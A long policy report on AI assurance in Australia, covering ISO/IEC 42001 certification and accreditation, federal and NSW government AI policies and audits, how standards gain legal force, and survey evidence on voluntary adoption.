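ISO uses the same sequence in its standards for quality and information security. According to Schellman, an American certifier, the AI standard expands clauses 6 and 8 to cover the effects of AI on individuals and the public. This matters for a hiring tool because it can harm applicants, who are neither the company's customers nor its staff.

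Annex A adds 38 controls, or specific safeguards, in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI, and dealings with suppliers and customers. A company can leave out controls that don't apply to it if it justifies doing so. Three more annexes contain guidance on implementation, examples of risk sources, and advice for different fields, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*.

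One of the controls requires the company to document how it verifies that a system works and what criteria it uses, but the company chooses those criteria itself.

### How a certified company can sell a poor model

Suppose the company decides that one group's selection rate must be at least 0.6 times the other's, and records that its customers recruit for jobs in which the groups' qualifications differ. Its tool scores 0.70 and goes on sale. The staff have completed their training, the risk register is up to date, and an internal auditor has confirmed that the team ran the test as planned.

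A certifier could examine all this and properly issue a certificate. A good auditor would probably ask why the company chose 0.6 when the four-fifths rule uses 0.8, but the standard, like the voluntary guardrails, sets no threshold that the auditor could use to overrule that choice. If 10,000 people from each group then applied, the tool would select 3,000 from group A and 2,100 from group B at the same rates.

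The certificate still has some value because clause 9 requires the company to keep monitoring the tool, and clause 10 requires it to look for the cause if customers complain about lopsided shortlists. A company with no management system might not keep the complaints. These requirements could plausibly lead certified companies to do better in practice, but evidence is needed to show whether they do.

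Buyers should also read the scope of a certificate. The company decides under clause 4 which activities the management system covers, so it could certify the team that makes its payroll assistant but not the team that makes its hiring tool. The compliance website AgentCertified points out that certification does not replace the conformity assessment that the European Union's AI Act requires.

### Who checks the certifier

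The value of a certificate depends on a chain of checks. The company audits itself first. A certification body then reads the company's records and interviews its staff. The accreditation authority, JASANZ, assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation authorities in different countries review one another through international associations, so a customer in Singapore, for example, has grounds to trust an Australian certificate. JASANZ belongs to two of these associations, the IAF for certification and ILAC for laboratories. In 2025 it took part in discussions about its fellow members forming a single organisation.

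The certifier, JASANZ and foreign accreditors can all do their checks without running the hiring tool, and each is further removed from it than the last. The certifier may see the report of the tool's fairness test, JASANZ checks how the certifier does its audits, and foreign accreditors check how JASANZ supervises certifiers.

NATA would be involved only if the company sent its tool to a NATA-accredited laboratory, which would measure the selection rates itself. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without such an outside test.

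Few certifiers in the JASANZ system can do this work. JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* names Intertek SAI Global as the first. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that there were four by 10 September 2026, including the Australian-owned A Good Certification Group. The article describes the company as one of four "worldwide", but that figure covers only JASANZ-accredited bodies.

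Overseas authorities have accredited other certifiers. BSI (2026), a British certifier that already had British and Dutch accreditation, announced in March that the North American authority had accredited it too. KPMG Australia was the first organisation that BSI certified to the standard. A certificate can therefore be credible even if JASANZ did not accredit the certifier, but a buyer should check that some recognised authority has accredited the certifier for this standard, because an unaccredited body can issue a certificate that looks much the same.

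Accreditation for AI audits raises the question of whether auditors know enough about AI. An auditor who has spent ten years on information security knows how to check that a company followed up its own findings, but may not notice that a test set overlaps with the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, addresses this problem by adding AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

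Certifying AI management systems is a new market, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) gives as the reason for setting specific competence criteria. The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) has one section on the general technical competence of personnel and another on determining the specific competence required. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the areas where AI is difficult to audit.

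The draft also covers conflicts of interest. Certifiers have an obvious conflict because the company being audited pays them and can hire a different certifier next time. ISO/IEC 42006 should lead auditors to question a threshold of 0.6 more closely, but they will still be auditing the management system and will have no alternative figure of their own.

### Self-assessment, customer checks and independent audits

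There are three types of assurance, depending on who does the checking. In first-party assurance, an organisation checks itself. In second-party assurance, a customer or someone else with an interest in the product does the checking. In third-party assurance, a body independent of both does it. ISO/IEC (2025) classed the certification of AI management systems as third-party assurance.

| | Cost | Independence | Access to the system |
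|---|---|---|---|
| First-party: the organisation | Usually lowest; mostly staff time | Little, though a separate internal team helps | Full for a system it built; often poor for one it bought |
| Second-party: a customer | Falls on each customer, who may repeat other customers' work | Independent of the supplier, but may be keen to buy | Whatever the contract allows |
| Third-party: a certifier or laboratory | Usually highest; the organisation being checked normally pays | No stake in the product, but depends on fees | Records and interviews for a management audit; the system itself for a laboratory test |

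Independence and access are hard to combine. The hiring tool's engineers can run any test on it, but they want it to pass. An employer considering buying it wants the truth but may get only a brochure and a trial account. The certifier has less reason than either of them to favour the product, but it examines the company's account of its tests rather than repeating them. A law can require companies to give independent testers access. The proposed duty to let the AI Safety Institute evaluate frontier models would give it access that few customers could negotiate.

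Government agencies have used all three approaches in cyber security for longer than in AI, with mixed results. Self-assessments are not always favourable. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim report on key financial controls of major entities* (July 2026) examined 22 large entities that must rate themselves each year on eight standard defences. Only one reported full compliance, down from five the year before.

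The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) found weaknesses in how some agencies reach their cyber security ratings. Of ten agencies, four assessed themselves, two hired an outside provider and four did some of both. Two self-assessing agencies said they had validated evidence only for the requirements they rated "compliant". When the auditor asked for the evidence behind a sample of ratings, four agencies could not provide all of it.

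An outside assurance report is useful only if the organisation that receives it reads it. Three of ANAO's four findings on IT governance concerned entities that relied on outside suppliers and did too little to check the suppliers' controls. Some had received assurance reports but had not properly reviewed them or acted on the risks. A lender or employer that files its supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without reading the scope would make much the same mistake.

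### Rules for the federal government's own AI

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) binds federal agencies through government policy, not law. The second version of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025, replacing the September 2024 version. It applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are mostly departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, and only encourages corporate Commonwealth entities to follow it.

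That boundary leaves out some agencies whose decisions greatly affect people. The government encouraged, but did not require, the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the national disability support scheme, to comply. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported in early 2025 that the agency had advertised for technology to "accurately predict support needs". Later that year, researchers could find no AI transparency statement from the agency.

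The first version of the policy had two mandatory requirements: each agency had to appoint an accountable official and, by February 2025, publish a transparency statement. The second version adds requirements for individual systems. The APS Academy, the public service's training body, says in *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* that every use of AI within scope now needs a named owner and an entry in an internal register, which the agency shares with the DTA every six months. Agencies must also train staff, manage AI incidents and document a strategic position on adopting AI.

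The Australian Computer Society (ACS 2025) explains that a use is in scope if its failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm. DTA's *Appendix A* excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checkers and web searches with AI features, and lists recruitment and automated decisions as areas agencies should consider carefully. The hiring tool would almost certainly be in scope if a department bought it.

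The department would then have to complete an impact assessment before deployment, covering fairness, safety, privacy, transparency, security and human-centred values (DTA 2026). An agency may use the DTA's assessment tool or build the tool's provisions into its own process. DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* requires an agency's own process to produce a risk rating at least as high as the tool would, which prevents the agency from designing an easier test. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor whether it works as intended.

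According to the Department of Finance's transparency statement, archived by ANU Cybernetics, staff have standing approval for low-risk uses of AI, such as drafting emails with Microsoft's Copilot. Staff who want to use AI in ways the central approvals don't cover must complete an impact assessment and register the use. The assessment rates the use as low, medium or high risk, which helps the department decide whether to allow it and with what extra controls.

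This is first-party assurance, because the agency that wants the system also assesses it. The government has added some outside scrutiny through an AI Review Committee, which had met by July 2026. According to Poole (2026), a deputy chief executive of the DTA, the committee gives independent advice on the most sensitive or high-risk systems before they go into use. Agencies do not have to take the advice.

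The DTA's technical standard of July 2025 has more for engineers. It covers systems that agencies build or buy, including tools for administrative decisions and public platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government’s use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its statements span the life of a system, and the DTA labels them "required" or "recommended". Since the standard is optional, "required" presumably describes what an agency must do to claim that it follows the standard, while the recommended statements leave more to its judgement.

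In Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*, Poole described the document as fitting into agencies' existing processes. That should make it easier to adopt, but harder for outsiders to tell whether agencies have adopted it. In March 2026, DTA (2026) said an addendum on AI agents would follow within months.

### New South Wales

Federal, state and territory governments have also agreed on a national framework for AI assurance in government. It grew out of safeguards New South Wales had already developed, according to NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*. Governments still run their own schemes, and the New South Wales scheme gives agencies less discretion in rating a system's risk than the federal scheme does.

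Under New South Wales's old assessment framework, an agency judged the risk of its own project, in a process that could take 40 hours or more. The new version begins with 16 questions about matters such as how autonomous the system is, what data it uses and which decisions it influences. Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* puts the time at 15 minutes. Built-in scoring turns the answers into a risk rating, and the framework then lists the actions that follow. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* explains that an agency cannot decide for itself, after completing the assessment, that it needs to do nothing more.

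For example, a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services would be rated high risk because it might collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive, according to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. The agency would have to arrange a privacy assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and accessibility checks. It would also have to refer the chatbot to the state's AI Review Committee, a panel of independent experts and officials chaired by former Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* describes the panel's role as advisory, which is also true of its federal counterpart.

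Fixed scoring makes it harder for an enthusiastic project team to understate a risk, and two agencies with the same system should get the same rating. But the score depends on accurate answers, and the same team may be the one answering. A team that didn't realise its chatbot would collect health information would get a low risk score. The score also depends on someone's judgement about how many points each answer is worth.

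The AI Operational Policy, issued in July 2026, requires agencies to register every use of AI and to refer high-risk and critical-risk uses to the committee. The policy is not mandatory for local councils, universities or outside suppliers (Gliddon 2026, *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*).

The state auditor's report covers the period before this policy. The Audit Office of NSW examined 15 projects at ten agencies that used AI heavily or stood to gain most from it. Thirteen projects had gone through the assessment framework. The other two were older than the framework, but the auditor noted that the framework applies throughout a system's life, so the agencies should assess them now. Four projects had no cyber risk assessment.

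All ten agencies kept a register of AI, but four of the registers listed only assessed uses, so they cannot be used to find tools that nobody assessed. Half the agencies had their own AI policy, and only one had adapted its procurement for AI, although much of the technology comes from suppliers.

The audit also describes a project that used the framework well. Since July 2024 the state has used AI to look for seatbelt offences in roadside photographs. The software only filters the images, and at least three people review a possible offence before a driver gets a fine. Images that show no offence are deleted promptly, and people never see most of them. Researchers at Monash University estimated that the program would prevent 17 to 26 deaths over five years. The case study describes the safeguards in detail but gives no error rate for the software.

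### What auditors and researchers found in federal agencies

Many federal agencies adopted AI before they had rules for using it. The national auditor found that 15 of the 27 agencies that had adopted AI before July 2023 had no AI governance framework, according to InnovationAus' *Most federal govt agencies adopting AI without a policy*. In a later count, fewer than 65% of the entities using AI had internal policies on its use, and 27% had policies on assurance. GovTech Review's *Audit finds agencies ramped up AI in 2024 with no policies* lists the Department of Industry, Science and Resources among those without a policy in June 2024. The department published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which advises businesses to have such a policy, three months later.

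The auditor then examined the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models in production, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*. It judged the office's AI governance arrangements only partly effective and made seven recommendations, all of which the office accepted. The office had no way to measure whether its AI strategy was working. Poole still thought it was ahead of most agencies, because its arrangements were mature enough to audit. She thought the audit showed the gap between "having a framework and having evidence that the framework is working".

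Transparency statements have had the most scrutiny, because anyone can read them. Researchers at ADM+S, a university research centre on automated decisions, published first results in ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* (2025), and a fuller study followed from Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* tracks the statements daily. Their counts and the government's look hard to reconcile:

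| Date | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ADM+S | 224 agencies; 29 statements easy to find, 101 after a deeper search |
| November 2025 | DTA list, given to the researchers | 92 agencies bound, all listed as having published |
| February 2026 | Weatherall and colleagues | 110 statements; none found for 30 other entities that may be bound |
| March 2026 | DTA | 94 agencies bound, all published; 20 voluntary statements |
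| June 2026 | ANU Cybernetics | 126 agencies; 112 published, 3 not yet, 11 exempt |

Most of the disagreement is about which agencies have to publish a statement. The first ADM+S figure works out at 45%, but its 224 agencies include many that the policy does not bind. The DTA's figure of 100% covers only the agencies that the DTA considers bound. The researchers thought the DTA's list of 92 agencies was too short. It also included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014. The researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it.

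The researchers' list of 30 is debatable too. It includes the Reserve Bank and the Australian Human Rights Commission, which may have good reasons to be outside a policy for the executive government. Nearly every agency the DTA counts as bound has probably published something, and the DTA was probably unsure who was bound during at least the first nine months.

The content of the statements is a bigger problem. Weatherall and colleagues read all 110. Fourteen agencies said they did not use AI, and the researchers could not tell whether another five did. Eight agencies that used AI did not record that they had appointed an accountable official. Fourteen statements, seven of them from agencies using AI, did not address human oversight, which the DTA's standard requires. The Australian Federal Police said it was exploring ways to "enrich data", which could mean cleaning up a recording or predicting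 who will commit a crime.

Nineteen statements met the standard but gave the reader almost no information. In its statement, for example, the Treasury denies using AI in ways that the public may interact with or be significantly affected by "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them significantly but a person is involved. The standard is at fault because it combines three different facts in one requirement and lets an agency comply by copying the wording. The researchers recommended asking about each fact separately.

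The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reached a similar view of the largest agencies in July 2026. The agencies had published statements where required, but the ANAO found that the statements did not describe their use of AI clearly and consistently. By June, the ANU Cybernetics tracker had found 175 clusters of shared wording and rated the health department's statement 0% original. Shared wording can be accurate, and it makes statements easier to compare, but it is a poor sign when agencies use AI for such different things.

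An agency that publishes a bad statement, or none, faces no penalty under the policy. Weatherall and colleagues add that courts have traditionally been reluctant to give a remedy for a breach of policy as opposed to legislation. The DTA collects links to the statements but "does not validate or endorse" them (*Australian Government AI transparency statements*, 2026).

Some things have improved since the researchers complained. The page of links that the DTA published in March 2026 is the central register they had asked for. Its list of agencies that must publish now includes the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which was missing from the November list, and no longer includes the defunct health agency. The DTA has also reviewed the statements and is preparing guidance on writing better ones.

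The industry department rewrote its statement on 25 August 2026, adding more than 5,000 characters, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. The department now states separately that the public does not interact directly with its AI systems and that a person reviews any AI-assisted decision that directly affects an individual or business. An auditor could test each claim, but the policy does not require the department to have them audited.

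## How a standard gains legal force

A standard such as AS ISO/IEC 42001 gains legal force through an Act, a regulator's decision, a court case or a contract, so no regulator can fine a company merely for ignoring it. There are five main routes, and who controls the wording depends on the route.

| Route | Who decides the content | Who can challenge it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law refers to a standard | A committee writes it; Parliament or a minister chooses it | Parliament, if it can disallow the instrument; anyone affected can ask a court whether the minister had the power | The penalty in the Act |
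| A regulator writes the standard | The regulator | Parliament and the courts, in the same way | The penalty in the Act |
| Compliance creates a presumption | A committee, at a government's request | In the EU, member states and the European Parliament; a company can also comply in another way | Nothing for departing from the standard; a fine for breaking the law behind it |
| A court treats the standard as evidence | A committee; the judge decides how much it matters | Either side, usually with expert witnesses | Compensation for the harm |
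| A contract requires it | The buyer and supplier | Either of them, before signing | Compensation, or loss of the contract |

### A law refers to a standard

A law can oblige people to follow a standard without reproducing it, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. The Federal Register of Legislation's *incorporated by reference* explains that the outside text becomes binding as if it were written in the law.

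Bicycle helmets are an example from Australian product-safety law. The Assistant Treasurer made the current rules under section 104 of the Australian Consumer Law. According to the explanatory statement in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Consumer Goods (Bicycle Helmets) Safety Standard 2024* (2024), a helmet must comply with every provision of any one of six standards, of which two are joint Australian and New Zealand standards and the others come from Europe and the United States. Before the minister made the rules, the ACCC consulted by email for four weeks and received 18 submissions, 14 of which supported this approach.

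The Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Standards* raises the question of whether a helmet complies if it fails the impact test in one standard and passes the impact test in another, but breaks some other rule in the second. Under the 2024 rules it does not, because the words "every provision" prevent a supplier from combining the easiest parts of two standards.

The Consumers' Federation also objects that suppliers do not have to show that a product complies before they sell it, which leaves consumers to prove a failure afterwards. The ACCC can bring its own case, and the maximum penalty for a company is at least $50 million, but someone must first discover that the product is faulty.

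A legislature can also adopt a standard with changes. The Australian Capital Territory Government applied the same six helmet standards to cyclists but removed some provisions so that riders could attach cameras and cable ties. It also removed provisions that would have made riders carry a brochure or label on using and caring for the helmet.

A minister could incorporate an AI standard in the same way, but the effect would depend on what the standard requires. Incorporating ISO/IEC TR 24027, the report on measuring bias, would achieve little because it contains no requirements. Incorporating ISO/IEC 42001 would require companies to run a management system, but they would still choose their own fairness thresholds.

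### A regulator writes the standard

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations get the first chance to write codes on illegal and harmful material. If the eSafety Commissioner thinks a draft code gives the community too little protection, she can write an industry standard instead. She rejected two codes in 2023 and wrote two standards, which took effect on 22 December 2024.

The standard for websites, apps and file storage also covers some generative AI services, chiefly those that people could use to make explicit or illegal images. It applies to platforms that distribute AI models too. Providers must take steps to stop their services from producing or spreading child sexual abuse material and pro-terror material. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The company withdrew the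 services from Australia two months later.

The Commissioner had to publish her drafts and invite comments, and either house of Parliament could have disallowed the final standards. The maximum penalty for a company is 150,000 penalty units, or $49.5 million at the 2025 rate.

This route suits AI reasonably well because the regulator can write requirements for one kind of service and one kind of harm, instead of borrowing a document meant for every industry. Its main disadvantage is that the regulator needs staff who understand the technology well enough to write those requirements.

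### Compliance creates a presumption

The European Union's AI Act sets some requirements in very general terms. For example, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the detail, and this has taken longer than planned. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes a *harmonised standard*.

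A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so following a standard on data quality creates no presumption that the system meets the requirements for human oversight.

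The standard remains voluntary. A developer may meet the law in another way, but must then justify its own method. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, which gives the committee much influence over what the law means in practice. A developer that breaks its obligations for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Australian building law similarly sets a level of performance, and a builder can either prove that a design reaches it or use a ready-made solution that the law deems to satisfy it. Standards Australia proposed bringing this approach to consumer goods in its submission on product-safety reform, *Consultation on the Treasury Laws Amendment Bill 2024* (2024). For hiring tools, the law could limit the difference in error rates between groups and deem a tool compliant if it passed a specified test.

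### A court treats a standard as evidence

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A published standard can help either side because it records what some informed people thought was sensible. The court decides how much weight to give it.

In *Jones v Bartlett* (2000), a tenant's adult son had walked into a glass door in a rented house and injured himself. The glass met the standard in force when the house was built, but the standard for new glazing had since become stricter. The High Court held that the landlords had not been negligent in leaving the old glass in place.

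An AI developer could follow every common industry standard and still lose in court, because a judge can find that the standards were too lax and that a careful company would have done more. A developer that ignored the standards would have to explain why.

Damages depend on the injury, not on how badly the company behaved, so a careless company may pay nothing if nobody is hurt. Negligence law is also better suited to physical injuries than to lost opportunities, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would usually do better under discrimination law. The proposed failure-to-prevent offence would give standards a similar role in criminal trials.

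### A contract requires it

An employer that buys the hiring tool could require its supplier, in the contract, to keep an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Because the standard sets no minimum selection ratio, the contract could also require a ratio of at least 0.8, measured every six months on at least 1,000 applicants from each group. If the ratio fell to 0.7, the employer could claim for its losses or, if the contract allowed it, end the contract.

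Contracts are a quick way to make a standard binding because they don't require new legislation. But they protect the buyer. Applicants whom the tool rejects are not parties to the contract and ordinarily can't enforce it, and the employer may accept a discount rather than pursue a dispute. Many contracts also cap the supplier's liability, sometimes at the price of the software.

### Which version is the law?

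Standards committees revise their work, so a law that refers to a standard has to specify which version applies. Section 14 of the Legislation Act 2003 sets the federal default. The Australian Parliament's *Guideline on incorporation of documents* explains that a legislative instrument can generally adopt an outside document only as it exists when the instrument commences, or as it existed earlier. Later versions apply only if the Act that authorises the instrument, or another Act, specifically allows them. Without this rule, an overseas committee could change Australian law by voting for a new edition.

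The helmet rules show how slow updating can be. The newer Australian and New Zealand standard dates from 2020. The ACCC consulted on it in July 2022, the minister incorporated it in March 2024, and according to the ACCC, suppliers could follow the old regulations until 21 September 2025. This delay is tolerable for helmets because human heads don't change, so an old standard can still be a decent test. One of the six accepted standards dates from the 1990s.

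AI tests go out of date much faster. Suppose an instrument made in 2027 required frontier companies to run a particular set of tests for dangerous capabilities. If the questions leaked into training data in 2028, a model might pass because it had been trained on them. The committee could publish new tests within weeks, but the law would still require the old ones until the minister made another instrument. In the meantime, a company could comply by running tests that experts knew were useless.

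If the law automatically adopts each new edition of a standard, a new edition could put a company in breach on the day it is published, and a developer can't retrain a large model overnight.

Businesses had complained of duplicate testing and slow updates under Australia's safety standards for consumer goods, according to the government's Office of Impact Analysis. The Treasury proposed letting these standards adopt outside documents "as they exist from time to time", and Parliament made the change in December 2024 through the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Fairer for Families and Farmers and Other Measures) Act*.

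Standards Australia had opposed automatic updates, warning that they could "effectively cede the power to make law in Australia to overseas organisations". It wanted a compulsory review of each new version instead, and offered its own technical committees for the job. That role would increase its influence, but its concern is reasonable because a foreign committee has no duty to consider Australian conditions when it changes a clause.

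A middle course seems best for AI. The Act could allow later versions of a standard, but only after the regulator had reviewed each one, published its decision and set a date for compliance. That date could be soon if the new version replaced leaked tests, but would have to be later if it affected how developers train models.

A standard may also refer to other standards, which have versions of their own. Under *Part A4 Referenced documents* of the Australian Building Codes Board's 2019 building code, a document cited in a standard generally applied in the version that existed when that standard was published. If a referenced document differed from the code, the code prevailed. AI standards often borrow definitions from one another, so an AI law would need a similar rule.

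### Paying to read the law

In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies held copyright and sold the texts. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The court therefore found an overriding public interest in releasing the documents.

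The court decided only that the Commission had to release these four standards on request. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to put them all online. The reasoning should also apply to harmonised standards under the AI Act, but it has no force in Australia.

Australian practice is less consistent. The Senate committee that checks legislative instruments holds that everyone subject to a law should be able to read it without paying. Its published guideline for rule-makers lists arrangements it has accepted, such as copies in public libraries or at an agency's offices. But according to the Federal Register of Legislation, agencies do not have to supply the documents their laws incorporate.

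Two of the American helmet standards are free online, and the other four standards are for sale. The ACCC can show people a copy at one of its offices, by appointment and subject to licensing conditions. This may formally meet the committee's expectation, but it is little help to businesses far from an ACCC office, such as a bicycle shop in Broome.

Standards Australia also has an online Reader Room, where Australian residents can read more than 4,500 standards for free for personal, domestic or household purposes, such as checking a cot. A small lender can't use it to find out its obligations, because that purpose is commercial.

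A copy of AS ISO/IEC 42001 is cheap for a frontier company and affordable for most lenders, though the cost rises when a standard depends on several others. Price matters more to people who don't sell AI but may need the text to find out whether a company has broken the law, such as a journalist or a community legal centre preparing a case for a rejected applicant.

New Zealand does better on this point. Its *Legislation Act 2019* (NZLII, 2019) requires officials to make copies of a document publicly available, give their reasons and invite comment before they rely on the general power to incorporate it. The Australian Capital Territory's law on professional engineers, published by AustLII, provides for free inspection of some incorporated documents, but not of Australian Standards.

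Sales of standards help fund the work of writing them. If the Australian Standards for AI incorporate a document that is for sale, the government could pay for a licence that lets everyone in the country read it. The licence would probably cost little compared with the rest of the scheme.

### Private committees and public law

Free copies of standards would not address the more serious complaint that private committees end up making law about people's rights. A fairness threshold, for example, helps decide who gets a job interview. If a minister incorporates it into law, unelected committee members will have chosen it, including employees of companies that sell hiring tools. A presumption of conformity can have nearly the same effect even if the standard is voluntary, because few companies will pay lawyers to defend a different threshold.

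Defenders of the system point first to Parliament's power to disallow legislative instruments. A member of either house can move to disallow an instrument within 15 sitting days of its tabling, and if the motion succeeds the instrument loses its force. This is a check on the eSafety Commissioner's standards. But Parliament could not disallow the helmet standard, because it belongs to a scheme between the federal, state and territory governments, and the Legislation Act exempts instruments made for such schemes. Disallowance also can only remove a bad threshold, not replace it with a better one. And if an instrument automatically adopts later versions of a standard, Parliament can consider the instrument but not each new edition.

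Public comment is the next safeguard, and it can change a standard before it is final. After technology companies and privacy groups objected to eSafety's drafts, the Commissioner clarified in the final standards that providers did not have to weaken encryption. But comment works best for organisations that know a draft exists and have time to read it. The 18 submissions on helmets came from retailers, importers, engineers and others with a professional interest, and from some individuals.

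Governments can write the text of a standard themselves. In Europe, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. Australian ministers already do this for vehicles. In February 2026 an assistant minister approved changes to the national rules on blind-spot systems, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Australian Design Rule 105/00* (2026). Even when unused, this power gives standards committees a reason to take objections seriously, because they know the government can replace their work.

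New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee has sensible guidance on what to delegate. Its examples of suitable documents include long technical texts that affect few people, and technical details of an internationally agreed policy that Parliament has already approved. A method for calculating a confidence interval fits that description fairly well, but the acceptable gap between men's and women's chances of getting a loan doesn't, because it affects many people and is mostly not a technical matter.

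### Where the Australian Standards for AI fit

The published plans suggest that an Act would set the duties, perhaps with a minister or regulator writing the details. Xinhua reported in November that the legislation itself would set the standards for frontier companies. Neither that report nor White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* names a consensus standard that companies would have to meet.

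A second layer of rules will almost certainly supplement any Act. The law firm Gadens reports that Albanese does not intend to legislate for every possible event and wants the framework to keep pace with technology. Keeping pace is hard to do through an Act alone. Another law firm, Lander & Rogers, cautions that there is still little detail about the regulation's form and content.

The most important choice is who writes the second layer. A regulator could write it, as the eSafety Commissioner did, or a minister could incorporate international documents, as with helmets. The Act could also combine these approaches, taking measurement methods from committees and leaving the thresholds to the minister, so that each group does what it is good at.

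Parliament should also decide expressly whether it can disallow the detailed rules. Clayton Utz describes the August agreement at National Cabinet as a commitment shared by nine governments. If the Act sets up a formal scheme between those governments, rules made under it could be exempt from disallowance, as the helmet standard was. A clause in the Act could prevent this. Otherwise, the structure of the data-centre rules might create an exemption that also covers the safety rules, even though no minister had argued for it.

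California, New York and Illinois let frontier developers satisfy some state obligations by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, as described in Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Australia could accept compliance with European or American rules in the same way. This would save companies from preparing several versions of the same safety framework, and it might persuade more of them to offer their models in Australia. But a foreign government could then weaken protection in Australia by weakening its own law, unless the Australian regulator could withdraw its recognition.

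The Act will also have to specify the legal effect of meeting a standard. If meeting one created a presumption that a frontier company had met its duties under the Act, the company would have more certainty, and the regulator would have to produce evidence before acting against it. If compliance were only a factor for the regulator or a court to weigh, companies would have less certainty but more reason to respond to dangers the standard had missed. Because the risks of frontier models are so poorly understood, the weaker form looks safer, at least until the tests have a track record.

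Deployers may instead face AI requirements set by their industry's regulator. Maddocks reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, separates everyday harms from the new risks of frontier systems and expects existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields. APRA could write such requirements for banks under powers it already has, but a small lender outside its supervision would be subject only to general law and its own contracts.

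The government allowed three weeks for comments on its September paper, from 18 September to 9 October, according to PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*. Standards Australia allows three times as long for a draft standard. The frontier duties came a month after comments closed. To claim that it consults the public better than a private committee does, the government will need to publish the draft safety clauses and give people longer to read them.

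## How voluntary standards and binding laws have worked in practice

Companies don't always obey binding laws, even those that carry fines, and some follow standards that no law requires. Comparing the two approaches requires evidence on how many organisations adopt the rules, how their behaviour changes, how long the rules take to have an effect, and what they cost. For AI, there is a fair amount of evidence on adoption, less on behaviour and very little on cost.

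### What Australian organisations report

The main evidence on Australia's voluntary guidance is Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the National AI Centre sponsored. In April and May that year, the market research firm surveyed 418 people who direct AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees, all of which were using AI or preparing to. It recruited respondents through an online business panel.

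The survey listed 45 practices. An organisation earned two points for each practice it had adopted and one for each it planned to adopt, and Fifth Quadrant converted the points to a score out of 100. An organisation that had adopted none of the practices but planned to adopt them all would score 50, which is above the average of 43 and high enough for "Implementing", the second-highest of four groups.

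The average had been 44 the year before, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024). With about 400 respondents a year and such widely spread scores, a change of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The first edition, in 2021, rated 8% of organisations "mature" (Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*). In 2025, 12% were in the top group, but the two figures are not comparable because Fifth Quadrant has revised the index since 2021.

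When asked which AI standards or guidelines they had in place, 46% of respondents named the AI Ethics Principles, 36% the ISO management-system standard and 33% the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which was then about seven months old. Only 6% had none. But "in place" could mean anything from being certified to having a copy of the document. The lowest-scoring group had adopted only four or five of the 45 practices on average, yet 81% of that group reported having some AI standard or guideline.

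Respondents also rated their own performance from 0 to 10. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) compares the share who gave themselves at least 8 with the share who had adopted a related practice:

| Area | Rated themselves 8 or higher | Had adopted a related practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 58% | 23% had oversight measures suited to autonomous or self-learning systems |
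| Explaining decisions and handling challenges | 57% | 30% had a way to help members of the public whom AI had harmed |
| Monitoring and auditing | 56% | 31% had ongoing audits |
| Testing | 54% | 34% tested regularly and rigorously |
| Accountable leadership | 51% | 25% had clearly assigned roles |

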